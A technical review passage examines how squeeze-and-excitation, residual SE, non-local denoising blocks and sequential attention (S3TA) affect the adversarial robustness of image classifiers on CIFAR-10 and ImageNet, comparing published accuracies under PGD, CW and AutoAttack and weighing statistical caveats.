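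Testing a second module on the same network helps separate the effect of CBAM from that of gating in general. Puhan and Priya also tried SimAM, which weights each feature value by a fixed formula and has no trainable parameters. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 3.15 points, more than CBAM did, so a gate can help without adding capacity, at least on that network. The same control would be useful in a study of robustness.

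The usual budgets are also too large for comparing networks with standard training. At 0.05, nearly every network that Agrawal and colleagues attacked with PGD had lost almost all its accuracy, which leaves little room for a difference. Wasserman's smallest budgets were more informative because both of his skin-lesion networks still classified many images correctly. An experimenter can avoid choosing a budget by finding the smallest perturbation that changes each image's classification, as FAB and the original Carlini–Wagner attacks try to do. If the median perturbation is 0.5/255 without the module and 0.7/255 with it, the module has made the network harder to attack, even though both networks would fail completely at 8/255.

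## Squeeze-and-excitation under adversarial training

Comparisons with and without a module are more informative under adversarial training, because the plain network still classifies many attacked images correctly and a module can raise or lower that accuracy. Two detailed studies of SE in this setting reached conflicting results. Huang and colleagues found that the standard block lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A year later, in *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues found that SE raises it on ImageNet. They attributed the disagreement to the reduction ratio $r$, the factor by which the block narrows its hidden layer.

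### Five versions of the block on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues used a residual network with 33 blocks and 265 million parameters. Each block is a "bottleneck", which applies a 1 × 1 convolution to mix the channels at each position, then a 3 × 3 convolution, then another 1 × 1 convolution. They trained the network with TRADES for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD at 8/255, and repeated each experiment several times. The table gives their results in per cent for five versions of SE. CW-40 is a 40-step attack on the Carlini–Wagner loss. The last column is the accuracy under CW-40 divided by the accuracy without an attack, which is roughly the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

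| Version of SE | $r$ | Parameters (millions) | No attack | PGD-20 | CW-40 | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 265 | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 | 64.4 |
| Standard: end of the branch | 16 | 296 | 84.56 | 56.87 | 54.52 | 64.5 |
| After the 3 × 3 convolution | 16 | 273 | 85.26 | 57.10 | 54.77 | 64.2 |
| On the shortcut | 16 | 293 | 85.20 | 57.04 | 54.94 | 64.5 |
| Before the branch | 16 | 293 | 85.81 | 57.31 | 55.32 | 64.5 |
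| Residual SE | 16 | 296 | 85.75 | 57.86 | 55.95 | 65.2 |
| Residual SE | 32 | 281 | 85.22 | 57.98 | 55.54 | 65.2 |
| Residual SE | 64 | 273 | 85.61 | 57.77 | 56.05 | 65.5 |

The standard block lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.62 points, and the other three conventional positions lowered it by 0.18 to 0.45. Huang and colleagues conclude that all four hurt robustness, but the effect of the block placed before the branch depends on the attack, since it raised accuracy under CW-40 by 0.25 points. CW-40 was the stronger attack on every network in the table, so its figures are the tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy.

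Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The network without SE had a standard deviation of 0.21 points under PGD-20. If each average covers three runs, as in the study's main comparisons, and the other networks vary as much, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. The standard block's drop is more than three times that, but the 0.18-point drop for the block before the branch is about what chance would produce.

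Residual SE was the only version that raised accuracy under both attacks. It adds a parameter-free connection around the SE block, so at $r = 16$ standard and residual SE both have 296 million parameters. Extra capacity therefore cannot explain why residual SE was more accurate than standard SE, by 0.99 points under PGD-20 and 1.43 under CW-40.

Residual SE also improved robustness in a stronger network. Huang and colleagues first improved the block by splitting its convolutions into parallel and hierarchical groups. Adding residual SE then raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.48% to 60.48% under PGD-20 and from 56.94% to 57.78% under CW-40. On CIFAR-100, the gains were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.26 points. The hierarchical grouping alone had raised PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost two points, about twice as much as residual SE.

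### Does SE suppress channels too strongly?

In residual SE, a channel $u$ with gate $s$ becomes

$$u + s\,u = (1+s)\,u$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier lies between 1 and 2, and the block cannot remove a channel. Huang and colleagues think this keeps the gates from suppressing or amplifying channels too strongly.

A standard gate never exceeds 1, so it cannot amplify a channel in absolute terms, but it can amplify one channel relative to another. Gates of 0.9 and 0.01 change the ratio between two channels by a factor of 90, whereas residual SE can change it by a factor of at most 2. This limit on the ratio probably matters more than the multiplier's range of 1 to 2, because halving the weights of the convolution before the block would have the same effect as changing that range to 0.5 to 1.

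The results for SE on the shortcut are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. There, the gates multiply the same content again in every block, so a gate of 0.9 in each of the 11 blocks of one stage would leave only about 31% of what entered the stage. If suppression were the main problem, this position should be the most harmful, yet it lowered accuracy under CW-40 by only 0.13 points, versus 0.55 for the standard block. The network may have learned to keep its shortcut gates close to 1. Measuring the gates would show whether it did, but Huang and colleagues report only accuracies.

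The extra connection also limits how far an attacker can move the multiplier, which could explain the benefit of residual SE equally well. Let $a$ be the number that the sigmoid turns into the gate $s$. For a small change in $a$, the relative change in the multiplier, per unit of $a$, is

$$\text{standard SE: } 1-s \qquad\qquad \text{residual SE: } \frac{s(1-s)}{1+s}$$

The expression for standard SE approaches 1 as the gate closes, while the one for residual SE never exceeds about 0.17. If an attacker shifts $a$ by 0.1, the multiplier of a nearly closed standard gate changes by about 10%, and a residual multiplier by less than 2%.

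Neither explanation seems complete, judging by the share of correctly classified images that survived CW-40. That share was about 64% without SE and almost the same with SE in any of the four conventional positions, so the standard block's lower robust accuracy mostly reflects its lower accuracy on unperturbed images. If attacks were exploiting the gates, the share should have fallen, unless adversarial training had protected the gates in a way that reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. Residual SE raised the share by about one percentage point.

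An experiment could separate the two explanations by computing the gates from the unperturbed image, holding them fixed, and attacking the rest of the network. If residual SE lost its advantage over standard SE under this restricted attack, the advantage would come from its gates being harder to manipulate. If the advantage remained, excessive suppression would be the more likely cause. The experiment would only diagnose the cause of the advantage, not measure robustness, since a real attacker can also change the gates.

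### A gain on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues tested SE in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As in RegNet networks, they placed the block directly after the 3 × 3 convolution and set the reduction ratio to $r = 4$. That position has fewer channels than the end of the branch, so even a block with a small reduction ratio adds fairly little computation. They trained with Fast-AT, a form of adversarial training that takes one gradient step per perturbation, because many-step training on ImageNet is slow. They tested on all 50,000 validation images.

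SE raised accuracy on clean images from 56.05% to 57.83%, a gain of 1.78 points. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, accuracy rose from 30.59% to 32.64%, a gain of 2.05 points. The gain was 2.28 points at 2/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255.

In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues changed the depth, width and first layers of the ResNet-50, and then added SE. They trained each version three times. At 4/255, SE raised average accuracy from 34.90% to 36.43%, with standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.17 points respectively. The gain of 1.53 points is about seven times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

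One reservation about these figures is that Peng and colleagues tested SE on its own with ten-step PGD, and used AutoAttack on ImageNet only for their complete redesign. The redesigned ResNet-50 gained 8.81 points under 100-step PGD and 9.18 under AutoAttack, so the stronger attack did not reduce the combined benefit of the changes. This makes it less likely that SE's gain came merely from making PGD fail.

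The other reservation is that the baseline was weak. The plain ResNet-50 trained with Fast-AT had 30.59% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255. A ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, which uses many-step PGD, had 38.96% accuracy under a 100-step attack. A module may help a weakly trained network more than a well-trained one, and Peng and colleagues did not test SE alone on ImageNet with the slower method.

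### The reduction-ratio dispute

Peng and colleagues suspected that ordinary SE had failed in Huang and colleagues' tests because those tests used only $r = 16$. To check, they trained WRN-22-10, a wide residual network with 22 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10 with SE at each of six ratios. All figures are percentages, and the attack budget is 8/255.

| $r$ | No attack | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Change under AutoAttack | Share surviving AutoAttack |
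|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | 83.82 | 52.64 | 48.38 | – | 57.7 |
| 2 | 86.95 | 53.48 | 49.14 | +0.76 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 86.75 | 53.52 | 49.13 | +0.75 | 56.6 |
| 8 | 86.48 | 53.39 | 49.11 | +0.73 | 56.8 |
| 16 | 84.97 | 53.04 | 48.89 | +0.51 | 57.5 |
| 32 | 83.61 | 52.24 | 48.20 | −0.18 | 57.6 |
| 64 | 82.90 | 51.43 | 47.44 | −0.94 | 57.2 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack falls at every step from $r = 2$ to $r = 64$. Peng and colleagues report no spread between runs, so any single difference in the table could be partly chance. The overall order is more convincing, because if $r$ had no effect, the six results would come out in this order only once in 720 times. However, the differences between $r = 2$, 4 and 8 are negligible, and most of the decline comes after $r = 16$.

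The size of the hidden layer may explain this. The first stage of WRN-22-10 has 160 channels, so all 160 gates depend on just two or three hidden units at $r = 64$, compared with 80 at $r = 2$. A block with only two or three hidden units can hardly adjust its channels separately, but it still rescales them in response to the image.

This trend cannot explain why the two studies disagree, because Peng and colleagues also found a gain at $r = 16$. Their $r = 16$ network most closely matches Huang and colleagues' network with SE after the 3 × 3 convolution. Both comparisons use CIFAR-10, the same budget, the same ratio and nominally the same position, but adding SE raised accuracy under PGD-20 in Peng and colleagues' study and lowered it in Huang and colleagues'.

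| | WRN-22-10 | Bottleneck network |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Two 3 × 3 convolutions | 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 1 × 1 |
| Parameters without SE | 27 million | 265 million |
| Added by SE at $r = 16$ | About 0.2 million | 8 million |
| Training loss | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
| Change without attack | +1.15 | −0.21 |
| Change under PGD-20 | +0.40 | −0.39 |

The parameter count for SE in WRN-22-10 is an estimate that assumes one SE block in each of the network's nine residual blocks. The training loss is also inferred, from the accuracies of the WRN-22-10 without SE. These exactly match the accuracies that Peng and colleagues report elsewhere for standard adversarial training, including 48.38% under AutoAttack, whereas their TRADES version scored 51.06%.

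Seed variation could account for part of the contradiction. If the standard deviation is 0.21 points, as Huang and colleagues measured, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.30, and the gain of 0.40 is weak evidence that SE helps at $r = 16$. The loss of 0.39 is somewhat more secure because it is an average over several runs. If there were three, the loss is a little over twice its standard error.

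Added parameters are a poor explanation for SE's gain in robustness. Assuming one SE block per residual block, even $r = 2$ adds only about 1.6 million parameters to WRN-22-10. In Peng and colleagues' results, WRN-28-10, which has ten million more parameters than WRN-22-10, all in additional layers, was only 0.07 points better under AutoAttack after standard adversarial training. SE gained 0.76 points with far fewer added parameters. In Huang and colleagues' network, standard SE added 31 million parameters and lowered robust accuracy.

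The training loss is a more plausible cause. Peng and colleagues combined SE with a different depth and width and a smooth activation function, and trained the redesigned networks with several losses. For WRN-22-10, the redesign gained 2.92 points under AutoAttack with standard adversarial training but only 0.65 with TRADES. For WRN-28-10, the gains were 3.51 and 0.31 points. TRADES already penalises changes in the network's predictions near each image, so the redesign may have had less left to improve.

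The type of block seems to matter too, because the pattern did not hold for ResNet-50, which uses bottleneck blocks. On that network, the redesign gained 0.97 points with standard adversarial training and 1.32 with TRADES. SE is only one part of the redesign, so these figures don't show how SE's own effect depends on the loss. Measuring that would require training both kinds of block with both losses, with and without SE at the same ratio, using several seeds for each combination.

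### Accuracy and robustness

Robust accuracy can rise because the network classifies more clean images correctly, because a larger share of those images remains correctly classified under attack, or both. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of SE at small ratios came entirely from higher clean accuracy. At $r = 2$, clean accuracy rose by 3.13 points but accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.76, and the share of correctly classified images that remained correct under attack fell from 57.7% to 56.5%.

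The fall could occur without SE making any individual image easier to attack. Suppose that the network with SE correctly classified every image that the plain network did, plus another 313 of the 10,000 test images, and that the attack succeeded on the same subset of the original images for both networks. If 76 of the 313 new images stayed correctly classified under attack, the result would match what Peng and colleagues measured. The new images are likely to be difficult ones close to a decision boundary, so few would be expected to withstand the attack. Even so, the extra robust accuracy at $r = 2$ is not evidence that the gates block adversarial noise.

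On ImageNet, adding SE to ResNet-50 improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 54.6% to 56.4% at 4/255, and it also rose at 2/255 and 8/255. But when Peng and colleagues added SE after changing the network's depth, width and first layers, accuracy under attack rose only from 60.2% to 60.5% at 4/255 and stayed at 27.3% at 8/255. The other changes may already have provided the protection that SE gave the original ResNet-50, so that adding SE mainly affected ordinary accuracy.

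### SE compared with other design changes

Peng and colleagues tested other modifications of the same ResNet-50 with the same training, which gives a sense of scale. The table shows the change in the surviving share, in percentage points, from each modification alone under PGD at 4/255. The unmodified network's surviving share is 54.6%.

| Modification | Change without attack | Change under ten-step PGD | Surviving share (%) |
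|---|---|---|---|
| SE, $r = 4$ | +1.78 | +2.05 | 56.4 |
| SiLU activation | +2.14 | +3.48 | 58.5 |
| GELU activation | +1.43 | +2.53 | 57.6 |
| Later downsampling | +1.03 | +2.49 | 58.0 |
| Wider first layer | +1.24 | +1.47 | 56.0 |

SiLU is Swish with $\alpha = 1$, and GELU is a similar smooth function. Replacing ReLU with SiLU adds no parameters, and it gained about 1.4 points more under attack than SE did. "Later downsampling" changes the stem, the layers that first process the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 shrinks the image twice in its stem, and the modified version delays the second reduction until the first residual block.

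SE thus helped this network but was one of the weaker changes. The ranking may not carry over to other training methods. Huang and colleagues found that, under ordinary TRADES training, ReLU matched or outperformed smooth functions in most comparisons. SiLU started to help only with longer training and weight averaging.

### Later comparisons

A later experiment on ImageNet gave a contrary result. Besides the 1.34-point loss for ResNet-50 described earlier, *EasyRobust* reports results for a ResNet-101 adversarially trained for 90 epochs with and without SE. SE raised its accuracy on unperturbed images from 69.51% to 71.11% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 41.04% to 37.18%. SE also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unperturbed images, by 1.58 points.

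AutoAttack ran on 5,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The choice of test images could explain the loss for ResNet-50, but not the 3.86-point loss for ResNet-101. No repeated training runs are reported, so chance differences between runs remain a possible explanation.

The paper also does not state the reduction ratio or the position of the block. If the toolkit used the standard design, with $r = 16$ at the end of the branch, it would differ from Peng and colleagues' version on both. The training method and the attack differ as well. In both sets of experiments, SE adds roughly 1.6 to 2.2 points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet after adversarial training, but the network also becomes more robust in only one of them.

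Comparisons of whole network families again give mixed evidence. RegNetY is a version of RegNetX with SE blocks, and Peng and colleagues trained two sizes of each with Fast-AT. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, RegNetY outperformed RegNetX by 0.97 points at the smaller size and 3.26 points at the larger. But the larger RegNetY has slightly fewer parameters than the larger RegNetX, despite its SE blocks, so the two must also differ in depth or width.

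In the *EasyRobust* results, ResNeSt-50 scored 38.52% under AutoAttack, compared with 34.9% for ResNet-50. ResNeSt weights channels with split attention, a module related to SE. But it also divides its convolutions into groups and has a different stem, and in Peng and colleagues' experiments, changing the stem alone improved robustness more than adding SE did.

Channel attention also helped in a different kind of defence, described in *MAPE* (2026), where a network cleans an image before passing it to a separate classifier. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, adding channel attention to the cleaning network improved the defence at all three depths tested. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, but they were computed on a ShuffleNet and transferred to a ResNet-34. An attacker who never computes gradients through the cleaning network cannot deliberately manipulate its gates, so the result supports using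 channel attention to remove noise but does not test its main weakness.

Researchers still use SE networks to test new training methods. *SORA*, for example, includes SENet-18, a ResNet-18 with SE blocks, among its networks for fast adversarial training. No ablation published from 2024 to 2026 seems to isolate ECA or CBAM in an adversarially trained classifier. Testing ECA would be informative because it lacks SE's bottleneck, the narrow hidden layer whose width is set by the reduction ratio. If ECA also lowered robust accuracy in the network of Huang and colleagues, as SE did, the bottleneck could not be the cause.

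### Channel attention in the leading robust networks

Networks with channel attention have ranked high on RobustBench, the public leaderboard. Huang and colleagues built residual SE with $r = 64$ into a family called RobustResNets. In December 2022, the smallest of these networks ranked seventh on CIFAR-10 with 63.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, after training with 500,000 extra images. It had 19 million parameters, while the six networks above it each had at least 250 million more.

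Peng and colleagues' largest network later took first place. It was a redesigned WRN-70-16 with SE at $r = 4$, SiLU, and a different depth, width and stem. Its advantage over the ordinary WRN-70-16 depended on how much training data both networks had. A diffusion model generated the extra images to resemble the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Training data | WRN-70-16, AutoAttack (%) | Redesigned WRN-70-16, AutoAttack (%) | Gain (points) |
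|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.19 | 52.13 | 1.94 |
| With 1 million generated images | 65.02 | 66.33 | 1.31 |
| With 50 million generated images | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.38 |

The generated images raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy by 20.5 points, more than ten times the largest gain from the redesign. With enough data, the ordinary network may learn most of what the redesign would help it learn. But the gain from the redesign did not shrink in every network. With one million generated images, it stayed at about 3.5 points for WRN-28-10 and rose from 2.43 to 2.88 points for WRN-34-12. Peng and colleagues used 50 million images only for WRN-70-16, so it is unclear whether the gain would also shrink in smaller networks with that many.

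The remaining difference persisted under stronger attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports 71.00% for the redesigned network and 70.56% for the ordinary one after a longer series of attacks, a gap of 0.44 points. The 0.38 points under AutoAttack are 38 of the 10,000 test images. A difference this small between two single training runs could easily be chance. If it is real, SE is only one of the changes that might have caused it.

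Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the leaderboard, with these two networks in first and second place. By June 2026, a larger wide residual network, WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, held first place on CIFAR-10, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The ordinary WRN-70-16 was fifth on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100, and a WRN-28-10 was ninth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on CIFAR-100. Ordinary wide residual networks have no channel attention. The leaderboard ranks by robust accuracy, so the redesigned network with SE should still be above the ordinary WRN-70-16, and therefore in the top four on CIFAR-10.

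On ImageNet, the leading entry was Swin-L, a transformer. Among convolutional networks whose architecture the same paper gives, the highest-ranked was a variant of ConvNeXt-L, in sixth place. Standard ConvNeXt has no SE blocks either.

Networks with channel attention can therefore reach very high robust accuracy, but a network can also reach the top of the leaderboard without it. The rankings are weak evidence on whether adding SE to the leading networks would help, because the entries also differ in size, training data and training time, and include only the designs that researchers chose to train and submit. The CIFAR-10 list used in *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose, contains 98 models, the newest from 2024.

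## Self-attention and sequential attention in adversarially trained networks

Unlike SE and CBAM, self-attention moves information between positions in the feature map. Some researchers have added it to adversarially trained convolutional networks, and others have compared convolutional networks with transformers, which use self-attention throughout. The reported gains are often larger than those from SE. But much of the evidence comes from attacks that try to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class for each image, and these are much easier to withstand than attacks that succeed with any wrong class.

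### Averaging away noise in the features

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared the feature maps of ordinary and attacked images. On ordinary images, the channels they examined responded mainly to the object. On attacked images, the same channels also responded across irrelevant parts of the background. To remove this noise, they designed a block that averages each position with others that have similar features. For the feature vector $x_i$ at position $i$, the block computes

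$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\theta(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\theta(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_k)/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned 1 × 1 convolutions and $d$ is the number of channels. The weights sum to 1 and are largest for the positions that match position $i$ best. The block is "non-local" because a distant position can count as much as a neighbour. A further 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels of $y_i$, and a skip connection adds the result to $x_i$.

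For example, take three positions with two channels each, and leave out $\theta$ and $\phi$. Positions A and B lie on the object and hold (3, 0) and (3, 0.6), where the 0.6 is noise. Position C lies on the background and holds (0, 3). For B, the weights are about 0.44 on A, 0.56 on B and 0.003 on C. The average therefore reduces the noise from 0.6 to about 0.35 and barely changes the first channel. But if the attacker adds the same 0.6 to A, the second channel of the average is about 0.61, so the block removes none of the noise. Like the channel averages in SE, this average reduces independent noise but not aligned noise.

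Xie and colleagues added four of these blocks to a ResNet-152, one at the end of each stage. They trained it on ImageNet with 30-step PGD at a budget of 16/255, four times the more common 4/255. In both training and white-box testing, PGD pushed each image towards a random wrong class, but any wrong answer counted as an error. The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under ten steps of PGD, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps.

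The averaging did not improve robustness by itself. Without the final 1 × 1 convolution, accuracy under a ten-step attack was 52.1%, slightly below that of the plain ResNet-152. Under a 100-step attack, removing this convolution lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 36.8%. Without the skip connection, the network could not be trained. Xie and colleagues conclude that averaging removes useful signal along with noise, so the network has to learn to combine the averaged features with the original ones.

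### How much the blocks contribute

The paper's abstract compares the 55.7% with an earlier result of 27.9%, which came from an Inception-v3 network trained by a different method. The plain ResNet-152 accounts for 24.6 points of the 27.8-point difference, thanks to its architecture and a better implementation of adversarial training, and the attention blocks account for the other 3.2.

Xie and colleagues used two controls to test whether any extra layers would have done as well. One added four standard bottleneck blocks, which turns the network into a ResNet-164. The other added four "null" blocks, which keep the 1 × 1 convolution and the skip connection but omit the averaging. A null block has the same number of parameters as a simpler non-local block that compares features by their dot product. Under white-box attack, every version with averaging was more accurate than both controls, even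 those that averaged only over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood.

Xie and colleagues plotted the white-box results for the controls but gave exact figures only for a black-box test. The perturbation budget in that test was 32/255, and an image counted as correct only if the network withstood all five of the strongest attacks from a 2017 competition.

| Network | Accuracy under five black-box attacks (%) |
|---|---|
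| ResNet-152 | 43.1 |
| With 4 null blocks | 44.1 |
| With 4 local averaging blocks | 43.6 to 44.4 |
| With 4 non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2 |
| With 4 non-local blocks, as in the formula | 46.4 |
| With a non-local block after every residual block | 49.5 |

The dot-product version gained 3.1 points, and the null block, with the same number of parameters, gained 1.0, so about two thirds of the gain in this test came from averaging across the whole map. Local averaging did no better than the null block. However, these attackers could not compute gradients through the blocks, so they could not design perturbations to survive the averaging.

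The blocks also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unperturbed images from 62.32% to 65.30%. The share of correctly classified images that it still classified correctly under the 2,000-step attack rose from 62.9% to 65.2%. If that share had stayed the same, robust accuracy would still have risen by about 1.9 points, compared with the actual 3.4. More than half of the gain under the longest attack therefore corresponds to higher accuracy on unperturbed images, as it did for SE on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training seems necessary for either benefit, since after standard training the non-local blocks changed accuracy by only 0.17 points and the null blocks by 0.15.

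### A controller that takes several glances

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) introduces S3TA, a network that imitates the partial glimpses of human vision. S3TA first runs a ResNet-152 once over the image. It splits the resulting 28 × 28 feature map into 32 channels of "keys" $k_i$, used to find relevant positions, and 2,016 channels of "values" $v_i$, which hold the content. Both also receive 64 fixed channels that encode position, which would otherwise be lost when the model later sums over positions.

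A recurrent network, the controller, then takes several glances at this map. At glance $t$ it computes a query $q_t$ from its current state, compares the query with every key, and receives a weighted sum of the values:

$$a_t(i) = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q_t\cdot k_j)}, \qquad r_t = \sum_i a_t(i)\,v_i$$

The model sends four queries per glance. The controller uses $r_t$ to update its state, and the new state determines the next glance's queries. After the last glance, a small network turns the state into class scores. The first queries are the same for every image because the controller has not yet received any information about it, so in a model with two glances, only the second glance's queries can depend on the image.

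Zoran and colleagues trained separate networks for 2, 4, 8 and 16 glances. More glances add computation but no parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet under PGD attacks with random target classes and perturbations of up to 16/255. The top five networks were trained against 10-step attacks and the bottom three against 30-step attacks.

| Network | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
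|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.66 | 53.48 | 36.91 | 29.5 |
| S3TA, 2 glances | 72.30 | 55.08 | 40.13 | 33.97 |
| S3TA, 4 glances | 72.48 | 56.78 | 42.54 | 37.99 |
| S3TA, 8 glances | 72.14 | 56.02 | 42.63 | 38.48 |
| S3TA, 16 glances | 72.54 | 57.45 | 44.19 | 38.70 |
| ResNet-152, 30-step training | 63.62 | 53.30 | 39.56 | 36.18 |
| Feature denoising, 30-step training | 66.02 | 56.33 | 45.84 | 43.39 |
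| S3TA, 16 glances, 30-step training | 64.55 | 55.08 | 47.18 | 46.11 |

With either four or 16 glances, S3TA was more accurate after 1,000 attack steps than the plain ResNet-152 was after 100. Zoran and colleagues describe this as a "computational race", in which the defender can answer a longer attack by taking more glances. But extra glances helped little beyond four. Under 1,000 steps, accuracy rose by 4.5 points from the plain network to two glances, by 4.0 from two to four, by 0.5 from four to eight, and by 0.2 from eight to 16. The attack also reached its chosen class slightly more often with 16 glances (48.16%) than with four (47.50%). The results therefore support a benefit from a few glances, but not the idea that a defender can keep countering longer attacks by adding more.

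After 30-step adversarial training, S3TA was 2.7 points more accurate than the denoising network under a 1,000-step attack, although it was 1.5 points less accurate without an attack. Its lead therefore did not come from better ordinary accuracy, unlike that of feature denoising. Under attack, S3TA kept 71.4% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 65.7% for the denoising network and 56.9% for the plain one.

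The size of S3TA's lead over the plain network is less certain. Xie and colleagues reported 39.2% accuracy for their plain ResNet-152 after 2,000 attack steps, three points higher than the table's 36.18% after only 1,000. With the higher figure as the baseline, the lead would be about seven points instead of ten.

The larger feature map may also have contributed. An ordinary ResNet-152 shrinks the map to 7 × 7 by its last stage, but Zoran and colleagues removed two of these reductions, leaving a 28 × 28 map with 16 times as many positions. They do not say whether they made the same change to the plain network. Peng and colleagues made a ResNet-50 without attention more robust by delaying just one reduction. Zoran and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the glances by testing a ResNet-152 that kept the 28 × 28 map and averaged it.

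### Random targets and untargeted attacks

ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image. An attack with a random target may have to make a beagle look like a locomotive, when a much smaller change would make it look like another breed of dog. An untargeted attack can cause whichever error is easiest. Zoran and colleagues prefer random targets because they consider confusing two similar breeds a less meaningful failure. Random targets are reasonable for studying severe errors, but robust accuracy includes every error, and an image that is still classified correctly after an attack with one random target may be misclassified when the attacker can choose the easiest target.

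At 16/255, results depend greatly on whether the attack is untargeted or uses random targets. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran untargeted attacks on several versions of ResNet-152, using the first 1,000 test images. Zoran and colleagues later ran a 200-step untargeted attack on S3TA with 16 glances. The table compares these results, in per cent, with those for random targets.

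| Network | Random target, 16/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 36.18 | 6.3 | 39.7 |
| Feature denoising | 43.39 | 7.5 | 38.9 |
| S3TA, 16 glances | 46.11 | 9.8 | 46.75 |
| ResNet-152 with LLR | – | 6.1 | 47.0 |

At 16/255, S3TA's accuracy falls from 46% to under 10%, and its lead over the plain network shrinks from 9.9 points to 3.5. Feature denoising leads the plain network by 1.2 points, about one standard error on 1,000 images. At 4/255, where Qin and colleagues retrained both networks, the denoising network did slightly worse than the plain one. Non-local blocks therefore have a clear advantage only against attacks with random targets.

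S3TA does better at 4/255, where it leads the plain network by seven points. But Qin and colleagues' own method, LLR, reached about the same accuracy without an attention module. It adds a term to the training loss that keeps the loss close to linear around each image. S3TA might still improve a network trained with LLR, but nobody seems to have tried the combination. The comparison is also imprecise, because the networks may not have been tested with the same attacks. Zoran and colleagues' figures for the other networks are identical to those of Qin and colleagues and were probably copied.

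Even the accuracies measured under untargeted attacks may be too high. A stronger method runs a separate attack towards every wrong class. When Qin and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one adversarially trained network fell from 53.96% to 48.79%. They did not use it on ImageNet because running the attacks for 1,000 classes would have taken several days on 50 GPUs.

Zoran and colleagues tested S3TA against several stronger random-target attacks. Letting PGD start from 100 random points lowered accuracy after 1,000 steps by only about one point, and accuracy stayed at about 46% after 10,000 steps. Replacing PGD's signed steps with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel, was far more effective. After 250 steps, S3TA's accuracy was 36.83%, compared with 46.65% under ordinary PGD. The denoising and plain networks each lost about 11 points, so the ranking remained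 the same. Accuracy had held steady under longer PGD runs because PGD had stopped making progress, not because no better perturbation existed.

A gradient-free attack with 100 iterations did less damage than PGD to all three networks, so it gave no sign of gradient masking. But this attack was a weak test, because it left the plain network with 61.9% accuracy, close to its accuracy without an attack. Zoran and colleagues note that PGD is not necessarily the best attack for a sequential model.

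Visualisations of the model's attention suggest that a better attack might exploit where the model attends as well as the image features at that location. In one image perturbed to resemble a bloodhound, some of the model's queries moved from the main object to background branches that now looked faintly like a dog.

No independent group seems to have re-evaluated the trained S3TA networks, whose paper appeared before AutoAttack. The survey *Visual Attention Methods in Deep Learning* (2022) repeats the robustness claim and describes the model as inefficient. *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) presents a related design that takes its glimpses directly from the image. The paper tested it with a PGD attack at 2/255 that used only the gradient through the pathway that identifies what is in each glimpse. The attack may therefore have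 ignored the pathway that chooses where to look, which an attacker could also manipulate.

### Prioritising features with nonlinear attention

*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Liu and JaJa, 2018) uses a simpler design than S3TA, with a single weighted average at the end of the network. The network computes a global feature $g$ that summarises the whole image. A small ReLU network with 64 hidden units then scores how well the feature $l_n$ at each position fits $g$. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the weighted average of the $l_n$ replaces $g$ in the final classification. Liu and JaJa call the attention nonlinear because earlier designs computed the scores with a linear function.

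Liu and JaJa combined this module with a regulariser, an extra loss term that penalises the distance between the final features of an image and those of its attacked version. They tested the two parts separately as well as together, using adversarial training with five-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a narrow residual network on CIFAR-10. CW-100 is a 100-step attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss.

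| Version | No attack | PGD-20 | PGD-200 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.79 | 39.72 | 38.64 | 39.98 |
| Attention | 82.43 | 41.40 | 40.72 | 40.31 |
| Regulariser | 79.52 | 44.25 | 43.70 | 42.87 |
| Both | 81.20 | 45.20 | 44.54 | 44.26 |

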